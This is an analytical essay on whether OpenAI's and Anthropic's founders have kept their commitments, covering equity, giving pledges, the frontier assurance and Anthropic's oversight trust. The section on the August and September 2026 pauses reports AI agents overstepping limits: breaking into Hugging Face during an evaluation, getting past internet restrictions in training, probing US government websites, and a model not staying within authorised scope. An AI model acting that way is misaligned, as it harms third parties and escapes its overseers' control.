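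### How OpenAI describes its mission in 2026

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connected the removal of "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the change to the 2024 version of the statement, where OpenAI cut a longer text to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That sentence is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so the cut is weaker evidence that OpenAI's intentions changed than it looks. The attorneys general also based their terms on the mission in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which a change to a tax filing doesn't alter.

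A more important change came on 26 April 2026, when Altman (2026) published five new principles in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None contains a promise to stop competing. Altman instead expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Adaptability means OpenAI will change its positions as it learns more, though Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why it does so.

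The Charter and its stop-and-assist clause were still on OpenAI's website in June, and OpenAI has not announced that the new principles replace the Charter, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". But OpenAI had stopped drawing attention to the clause. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed the new principles and described its work as "guided by five core principles", a much weaker phrase than the "primary fiduciary obligation" of 2019.

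A share prospectus might show how much legal weight OpenAI gives its mission, since investors can sue over misleading statements in it. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026 and announced the filing only because it expected a leak, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) confirmed that the company had disclosed none of the terms, and no public version of the filing appears to have followed. Unlike Google's investors in 2004, OpenAI's prospective investors can't yet read what the company will tell them about forgoing profit.

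### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI held back some of its most capable models several times in the late summer of 2026, at considerable commercial cost. It reportedly did so for reasons other than the Charter, so these decisions are not strong evidence that the document still constrained it.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported the pause alongside OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules after the attack. Reuters had reported on 7 August that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. That level comes from the Preparedness Framework, a set of risk thresholds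 OpenAI first published in December 2023, more than five years after the Charter.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that got past internet restrictions during a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

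OpenAI acted on incidents, test results and a later safety policy. Nobody appears to have reported that it cited the Charter, or that the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release. The pauses are consistent with the Charter's promise to make AGI safe, and they suggest that OpenAI's leaders will accept some losses to avoid an accident. But a company guarding against lawsuits and regulation might also have paused after its software attacked another business. OpenAI paused only its own work and did not offer to help a safer competitor. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blamed the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models, even as the leaders of both companies called for a slower pace.

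## Founders who gave up equity or control

Altman has held no shares in OpenAI for years, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These sacrifices are better evidence of intent than a mission statement. Turning down shares looks like a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a founder who wanted only money would be giving up the only thing he wanted.

That inference can be wrong for several reasons. A founder who mainly wants to run an important company might gladly do so without shares. He might profit by other means, such as owning businesses that trade with the lab, or he might expect to get the shares later.

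OpenAI's founders all gave up ownership in December 2015 by setting it up as a charity, in which nobody can own shares. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could issue stakes to its staff, and Brockman and Sutskever received large ones. A founder who had foreseen this in 2015 would have given up very little. The published emails don't show that Altman, Brockman or Sutskever foresaw it, although Altman had wanted the staff to earn what a start-up might pay.

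### Altman's decision to take no shares

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged that answer at the 2026 trial because Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest. Altman confirmed in court that he has one through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this interest on its website in 2023 and called it a small investment by a Y Combinator fund. His Senate answer was therefore true of shares in his own name, but incomplete.

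Altman has given more than one reason for taking no equity in OpenAI. In a 2024 podcast interview, he attributed the decision to a rule that required most of OpenAI's directors to hold no stake. But it is not clear that the rule would have stopped him, because he, Brockman and Sutskever were only three of the eight directors in 2019. Holding no stake also let him keep his vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

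Altman's gifts came closer in time to the promises he made at OpenAI's founding. He testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. The second gift may have been the Y Combinator stock that OpenAI offered its first researchers. If the multiple was two, he gave a total of $11.25 million, a little under a third of Musk's $38 million. These amounts come from his own testimony, and he was already a successful investor. Still, if he had seen the nonprofit only as a way to attract other people's money, he probably wouldn't have given his own.

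Altman's pay from OpenAI is small. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts his salary at around $76,000 a year and says his wealth comes largely from outside investments, including Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion. Some companies he has invested in do business with OpenAI, so he can gain from its growth without owning shares in it. In May 2024, when he was one of Reddit's largest shareholders, Reddit agreed to supply OpenAI with data, and Reddit's share price jumped. OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's planned public share sale to bring closer scrutiny of such dealings.

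Altman also came close to receiving shares. In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for him, worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation investors were considering. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the directors had talked about paying Altman in equity but said they had not discussed specific figures. Altman told staff the reports of a giant stake were untrue.

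OpenAI restructured its ownership in October 2025, and Altman still received no shares. This is stronger evidence than his choice in 2019, because by 2025 the shares were clearly worth billions. However, two attorneys general and Musk's lawyers were examining the restructuring, and giving Altman a large stake would have made it harder to defend. No published term prevents OpenAI from giving him shares in future.

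Altman now says he was wrong to go without equity. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in late 2026, Brockman said he had urged Altman to take equity when they were setting up the company, and Altman replied, "I should have listened to Greg." Altman had earlier told Vanity Fair that not having equity was a "big trust-destroying thing". A costly signal ought to build trust when observers know how hard it is to send, as employers do in Spence's model, where they know how hard education is for each kind of worker. The public could not see what Altman wanted, and people who assumed that everyone wants money looked for a hidden payment.

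Altman's regret doesn't show that he was insincere in 2019, and if anything it suggests that he felt the loss. But the size of his sacrifice depends on what the shares seemed to be worth when he declined them. Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026, though OpenAI had hardly anything to sell in 2019. If Altman had seen one chance in a hundred of that outcome and otherwise expected nothing, a similar stake would have had an expected value of about $300 million to him.

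Sam Altman's lack of shares may have affected one recent decision. In September 2026 he said OpenAI would not go public that year because concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). A listing makes shares easier to sell, so a chief executive who has none may find it easier to wait. Anthropic, whose founders own a great deal of it, went public that November. But OpenAI's finance chief had reportedly already told staff that a listing was likely in 2027, so the delay may have cost shareholders little.

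### What Brockman and Sutskever received

Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake is about 3.5% of the company. OpenAI gave it to him in 2019, when its new for-profit arm received assets from the nonprofit, according to askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a copy of a WIRED report.

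Molo questioned Brockman about his September 2017 journal entry, in which Brockman had asked what would take him to $1 billion. Molo then asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) also describes the questioning about the $29 billion. Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears" and said his financial interests still came second to the mission.

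Musk's lawyers presented Brockman's notes as key evidence that he and Altman cared more about enriching themselves than about developing AI, according to Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. The entry is good evidence that, by September 2017, Brockman wanted to be very rich. It is not evidence of what Altman wanted, and Altman later declined the kind of stake that made Brockman a billionaire. It also doesn't show that Brockman had the same ambition in 2015, when he joined an organisation that could not give him shares.

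OpenAI responds that the charity became rich too. Quartz (2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $200 billion, and Altman told the court he did not believe he could have raised that much for a nonprofit through philanthropy. On these figures, Brockman's stake alone is worth about 15% as much as the foundation's. A charity may pay its officers reasonably, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation forbade using the charity's assets for anyone's private benefit. No court has decided whether stakes of this size complied with that rule.

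Sutskever told the court that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His conduct in 2023 shows that a founder with shares may still put the value of those shares at risk. He voted to dismiss Altman shortly before employees were due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If he then owned the same 0.8% of the company as in 2026, he was risking about $700 million of his own. He had been considering the dismissal for about a year, so he had time to think about what it might cost him. But he changed his mind within days, when the company seemed likely to collapse.

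Comparing Altman with Brockman also weakens the idea that a founder without shares will protect a lab's founding pledges. Both men supported the for-profit company in 2019 and the restructuring in 2025. Altman, who had no direct stake, was the one who told Microsoft in 2022 of plans to remove the nonprofit from formal control. If ownership had been the main reason for abandoning the original structure, Altman should have defended it more firmly than Brockman did, but there is no sign that he did.

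### Musk's donations and his refusal of equity

Musk's donations bought him no shares in OpenAI. In March 2019, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no stake in the new capped-profit company, according to the court order published by FindLaw. In a 2022 message that came out in the lawsuit, Altman reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity in the new company and he had not wanted it.

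Two years before that refusal, Musk wanted most of the company. Altman testified that Musk early on suggested a 90% share for himself, according to DW. Altman also said that Musk told him he needed control only at the start but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman, a defendant, had reasons to make Musk look greedy, but Musk himself testified that he had thought his equity should reflect his position as OpenAI's biggest backer.

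Musk most likely refused shares in 2019 because he did not want them without control. A small stake would have added little to his fortune and linked his name to a company he couldn't direct. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which suggests he still wanted to own OpenAI if he could run it. His refusal is therefore weak evidence that he was devoted to the nonprofit. His early donations are stronger evidence, because he could not get the money back and the charity had no shares to give him.

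### The judge's remark about self-enrichment

In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, March 2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Altman and Brockman had forsworn "any intent to use OpenAI as a vehicle to enrich themselves". The Obsolete Newsletter treated this as the key passage in the ruling and quoted Michael Dorff, a business law specialist at UCLA, who called the decision "a big win for Musk".

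The judge used the remark only to weigh whether freezing OpenAI's structure until trial would be unfair to either side. She reasoned that if a charitable trust existed, a short freeze would not be unfair to Altman and Brockman, because they had disclaimed any plan to get rich from OpenAI. She did not find that they had broken this commitment or that anyone could enforce it, and she refused to order the freeze.

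The judge also did not say in that passage where the two men had made the commitments. Just before it, she had quoted the certificate of incorporation, emphasising the words "not organized for the private gain of any person". That is standard wording for a charity, and it was a promise by the corporation, not by the two men. Her remark shows that she took the founders' disavowal of riches seriously before she had ruled on the evidence in Brockman's journal.

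The ruling also shows how few people can enforce a charity's rule against private gain. Musk and Zilis had accused OpenAI of self-dealing under a California law on transactions in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. That law allows suits only by the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorises, and the charity itself or its members, directors and officers. Musk and Zilis no longer held any of these positions, and the attorney general had not answered their request for authorisation, so the judge dismissed the claim.

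Dorff told The Obsolete Newsletter that directors who put their own interests first could be personally liable for the full value of what the public lost. That would make the promise very expensive to break. But OpenAI's bylaws made its directors its only members, so few outsiders besides the attorney general had the right to sue for self-dealing.

### The Anthropic founders' 80% pledge

Anthropic's founders kept their shares and promised to give most of them away. Dario Amodei described the pledge in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he shared on 26 January 2026, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Fortune (2026) reported that he was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and criticised wealthy people in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as useless or fraudulent.

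He published the essay five years after the company's founding, so Anthropic can't have publicly told its first recruits and investors about the pledge. The founders' interest in giving may be much older. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports co-founder Jared Kaplan's recollection that, as doctoral students, he and Amodei discussed which charities could do the most good. Kaplan told the story in 2025, when he was already very rich, but it is at least consistent with a long-standing intention to give.

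The founders' giving pledge is not legally binding. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Anthropic repeated the pledge in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, but described it there as voluntary and revocable. An investor who read that description could hardly complain if a founder withdrew. The wording leaves the founders entirely free to back out, but it is also honest, since they had signed no binding agreement to give and implying otherwise would have misled investors.

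The founders have not said when they will give or to whom. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which relays a Fortune report, they may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Founders could therefore keep the pledge by moving shares into foundations they run. They could no longer spend the money on themselves, but they would still decide what it funded.

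Nobody appears to have reported a completed transfer by late November 2026. KSL said at least one co-founder would donate within weeks, and many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. The pledge remains a statement of intent until the founder transfers the shares to a charity or donor-advised fund, after which he can't take them back.

Past pledges by the very rich are not reassuring. In 2010 Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates launched the best known, the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 22 American signatories who had died and found that only eight had kept the promise. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

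The pledge has also become much more expensive to keep. In January 2026 Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so the seven were promising about $21 billion in all. At the price of Anthropic's first public share sale in November, 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the same figure. The remaining 20% was worth $28 billion, or about $4 billion each, which is more than Forbes thought each founder owned in total when Amodei announced the pledge.

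### A stake of $10 billion

Suppose a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and has pledged 80% of them. Ignoring tax, he will give away $8 billion and keep $2 billion. If the company doubles in value before he gives anything, he will give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

| | Shares worth $10 billion | Shares worth $20 billion | Gain from growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's money without the pledge | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
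| Founder's money with the pledge | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Charities' money with the pledge | $8 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion |

If the company doubles in value, the pledge cuts his personal gain from $10 billion to $2 billion, which is still a powerful incentive. He may also care about what the charities could do with their $8 billion. If he values a dollar given to his chosen causes at half a dollar of his own, that $8 billion is worth $4 billion to him, and the growth is worth $6 billion in total. If he values the two equally, the growth is worth the full $10 billion, and the pledge has not weakened his incentive to grow the company.

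A generous founder could therefore have as strong a reason to expand as a selfish one. He might find it easier to justify taking risks with a new model, because he could tell himself that the profits would cure diseases. A founder who sincerely plans to give away 80% of his wealth probably didn't adopt a safety mission just to become rich. But he could keep his pledge to donate the money and still break the lab's safety promises.

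The temptation to revoke the pledge also grows with the share price. Withdrawing would save him $8 billion at the lower price and $16 billion at the higher one, but might embarrass him about as much either way. Giving some of the shares away early would be better evidence of his intentions, because he would lose any later growth in their value and the chance to change his mind.

### Control after the money has gone

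Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any profit. Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders, holds this share. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven can therefore decide.

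World Journal reported that an Anthropic founder can remain a member of Founder LLC as long as he keeps 2% of the ordinary shares he held when the company went public. A founder with $10 billion in shares could therefore give away $9.8 billion and keep his vote. Page and Brin, by contrast, generally lost the extra votes attached to their Google shares when they sold them. Because Anthropic's founders can keep their votes after giving away most of their shares, fulfilling the 80% pledge will not reduce their control.

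Altman's influence at OpenAI also depends on his office rather than on shares. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how his political goals were connected to it. At the trial, he said he had been thinking of running for governor of California. After his dismissal in 2023, he would return only if the old directors left and their replacements, in his words, "would work with me".

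Altman is now chief executive of both the foundation and the company it oversees. Molo asked him in court whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," he answered. The question was partly theatrical, since the decision belongs to the directors, but it shows why his lack of shares reassures so few people when he gave up the money but also asked for a more cooperative board.

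A founder who gives up shares has one less reason to break the lab's promises, but outsiders get no new way to stop him if he breaks them for another reason. Giving up control can give them a way, depending on who receives it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 because the founders had given the board that power, and they could have done so even if he had owned 10% of the company. DeepMind's founders gave control to Google, the company they wanted to restrain, so they gained no independent enforcer.

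By that standard, the most important thing Anthropic's founders have given up is the right to choose most of the company's directors, which the prospectus assigns to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But they may not have given it up completely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

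## Anthropic's assurances about the frontier and its oversight trust

Anthropic's best-known early assurance is that it would not advance the frontier of AI capability, meaning it would not release models stronger than any its rivals had released. The company does not appear to have published a promise in those words. Some people close to it say they heard one, so the dispute is about what its leaders said in private and what they allowed others to believe. Anthropic's promise of outside oversight is much better documented. In 2023 it set up a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose most of its directors.

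### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 with several colleagues. OpenAI announced at the time that they were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", which was OpenAI's summary of what they had told it.

Anthropic described its plans more broadly in May 2021, when it announced its first funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. It said it wanted to build more capable, general and reliable AI systems and then deploy them for people's benefit. Its intention to build and release stronger models was therefore public from its first year.

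Its certificate of incorporation did not rule this out either. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace those words with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version limits how advanced the AI may be.

Amodei has explained the departure several times since. He told Fortune in 2023 that his group at OpenAI believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that they also needed work on safety. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. His reported anger in 2019 over Microsoft's veto on mergers suggests that the deal at least damaged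 that trust.

People who think that bigger models are inevitable, and that safety research needs the biggest ones, have a reason to build at the frontier. They also have a reason to worry that doing so may speed up other developers.

### What Anthropic published, and what people heard

Anthropic came closest to a public assurance in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in March 2023. The company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing how they worked. In the same essay, it said that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on frontier systems.

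In the essay, Anthropic was describing its practice and aims. It did not say it would never release the strongest model on the market, and it gave no threshold that an outsider could have used to identify such a release. Readers could still easily have expected restraint, since Anthropic cited its wish not to speed up progress as a reason for past decisions.

The strongest claim of a private assurance involves Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, who invested in Anthropic's first round. In March 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that Amodei had told Moskovitz that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's chief executive made an investor a promise, or something very close to one. But the account is second-hand, and nobody has produced a recording or a written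 version.

Others in the same discussion said Anthropic employees had given them a similar impression, but most did not name or quote the employees. An employee who says "we don't want to push the frontier" may be stating company policy or only a personal hope.

Other investors read about quite different plans in Anthropic's fundraising documents. TechCrunch reported in April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, that the documents described plans for a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

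Anthropic could have trained such a model and kept it for research without advancing the frontier "with a launch", but investors don't usually put up $1 billion for a model that won't be sold. The documents are good evidence that by the spring of 2023 Anthropic's leaders expected to compete for the lead, whatever Amodei had told Moskovitz earlier.

| Evidence | Quality of the source | What it establishes |
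|---|---|---|
| *Core Views*, March 2023 | Anthropic's own published text | An aim and a past practice, but no promise about future releases |
| Amodei's remark to Moskovitz | Second-hand, about a named investor | A private promise, if the account is accurate |
| Remarks by employees | Mostly unnamed and unquoted | A widespread impression |
| Fundraising documents, 2023 | Company documents that a news outlet obtained | A plan to build the strongest models |

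Anthropic could have corrected the impression in a sentence but did not clearly do so before March 2024. It stood to gain from the impression, because many of the researchers it wanted to hire worried about an AI race. A company can't answer every rumour about itself, and Anthropic's silence doesn't prove that it planned to mislead anyone. But if Amodei did give Moskovitz the assurance, he knew that at least one person had got the impression from him.

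### The model Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic had already acted on the idea once. By its own account in *Core Views*, it trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

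Anthropic seems to have given no public reason in 2022 for not releasing Claude. In *Core Views*, it said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei added in later interviews that an early release might have set off a race between companies. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the previous winter's acceleration.

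In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a chance to own the most famous product in its industry, but hardly anyone in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular. Even OpenAI released ChatGPT only as a research preview. Anthropic was a small research company with no sales operation, and it did not need revenue soon because it had raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

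Sceptics can add that the company first told the story in the month it launched the product, when a reputation for restraint was useful. The model may also not have been ready. Anthropic had also shared its methods in April 2022, in a detailed paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, published with some of the data.

Even so, a founder interested only in money would probably have tried to sell the model, or at least show it off to the next investor. The decision to hold it back is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders were serious about not starting a race. It also fits a narrower rule than the one people later attributed to them, since Anthropic released its own model after a competitor had shown the public something similar.

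That rule may not have slowed anyone down. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

### Claude 3

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that Opus, the largest of its three models, outperformed its peers on most common tests. This was the first time that keeping the frontier assurance would have cost Anthropic revenue. Earlier versions of Claude had trailed GPT-4, so Anthropic could release them and still keep the assurance. By 2024 it also had large investors to satisfy. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion and paid the last $2.75 billion three weeks after the launch. If Anthropic had held Opus back until OpenAI released something better, it would have lost customers during the months when it had the most to offer them.

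People who thought Anthropic had broken its word pointed to its own figures, which showed Opus scoring 50.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-4 scoring 35.7%. By the end of the month, Opus had also passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' blind comparisons. These critics thought Anthropic had given OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry by selling the best available model.

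The company's defenders answered that a small lead over an ageing model did not *meaningfully* advance the frontier. They said GPT-4 was a year old and OpenAI almost certainly had something stronger in preparation. Opus led GPT-4 by only 86.8% to 86.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that other engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4.

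If Amodei used the word "meaningfully", it left Anthropic a way out, and on Claude 3 alone Anthropic's defenders have a reasonable case. But the company did not rely on that word. In the launch announcement, it gave the hypothesis that "being at the frontier of AI development is the most effective way to steer" the technology towards good outcomes. That policy differs from staying just behind the leaders, and Anthropic did not present it as a change. Three months later, it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said the model raised the industry's standard for intelligence.

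The release doesn't show that Amodei was insincere when he spoke to Moskovitz. He may have meant to hold back while nobody had started a race, then concluded after ChatGPT that holding back no longer achieved anything. But if he gave the assurance, he gave it in a form that let him drop it without telling anyone. Moskovitz had no contract to enforce, and the researchers who had relied on the impression had even less basis for holding him to it.

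By 2026 little was left of the idea. That October, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market again. He concluded from its share prospectus that its main business plan was to have its AI improve itself, that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed, and that it would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced its support for a public statement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

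### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Trusts usually serve named people, but this one serves the company's public mission. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Anthropic (2026), they hold no equity in the company.

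The trust owns a special share, Class T, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. That right grew in stages. A comment under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a 2024 press report that the trust then chose one of the five directors, and would choose two from that July and three from that November. Under the certificate of incorporation, the final stage would arrive eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 at the latest.

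The trust was slow to use these rights. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic announced a majority of trust-appointed directors only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. If the 2024 schedule held, the trust should have been able to choose three of five directors seventeen months earlier. Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust now elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027.

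The trust's majority did not last long. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published on 7 October, the forum writer loops listed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the trust's directors and its fourth seat as vacant. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by ordinary shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the one elected by preferred shareholders, who are mainly outside investors. Because the trust had left a seat empty, its directors and the shareholders' directors were tied at three each, which gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote as chief executive.

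Anthropic changed its board again for its initial public offering. Its prospectus says that Class T directors make up a majority of the board. But the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, and shareholders elect another three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. That article is an automated rewrite of a news report, though Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

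| Seats | In October 2026, before the share sale | After the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Trust alone | Four, one of them vacant | Three |
| Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | None | One |
| Shareholders | Three (two ordinary, one preferred) | Three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

If the trustees decided that Anthropic was taking reckless risks and wanted a new chief executive, they would need four directors willing to dismiss the current one, because they cannot do it themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace three directors at once. If the seventh director disagreed, the trustees could not remove that person without the committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela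 Amodei on the committee. The seventh director might well side with the trustees, but the founders would have had a say in choosing that director.

### What critics found missing

The agreement that governs the trust was still private when loops wrote in October 2026. Critics had complained about this since 2023 because Anthropic had disclosed that the agreement contained "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust's power grew, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages in its announcement. Anthropic also said that the company and certain long-standing groups of shareholders could enforce the agreement. No one else appears to have that right.

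Critics worried that investors could abolish the trust the first time it did something they disliked. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, partly answered this in TIME in May 2024. He said that Amazon and Google, the company's two largest corporate investors, held no voting shares, so they would not count towards a majority for rewriting the trust's rules. Readers still could not work out how many of the remaining shareholders would have to agree.

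The certificate of incorporation did not settle the matter either. loops reads it as requiring the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one, so any power to override the trust must be in the private agreement. Fortune (2026) described a paper that favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but points out that investors can end the trust by supermajority.

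Anthropic had a defensible reason for a failsafe. The trust was new, and nobody knew whether trustees with no money at stake would choose directors well. A founder who feared being stuck with a bad design might include a failsafe in good faith. The secrecy of the percentages is harder to explain, since publishing them would have done the company little harm if they were high.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the share sale has shifted this power towards people inside the company. Employees' votes come from another class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Generous employees may protect the mission better than outside investors would, but they work for the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

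Critics have also questioned the choice of trustees. Christiano left in April 2024 to join a US government safety institute. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Eminent outsiders may be harder for management to pressure, but they may also depend on management to tell them when a model is dangerous.

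### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic described the trust as a body "intended to operate" independently and denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees' influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published four days before the filing, had called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions, which makes the trust sound much stronger than Anthropic's description does.

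The company has also planned for the trust's disappearance. The Standard reports that directors must still follow the public benefit provisions if someone who is not bound by the mission acquires the Class T share. Anthropic says such arrangements "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any takeover of the board.

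Anthropic warned investors that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, NDTV Profit reported. It also said that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Having been warned that the company might choose safety over profit, buyers would struggle to claim later that it had deceived them. Like the purple box in OpenAI's 2019 contracts, these warnings protect the company's freedom to keep its promises but don't require it to keep them.

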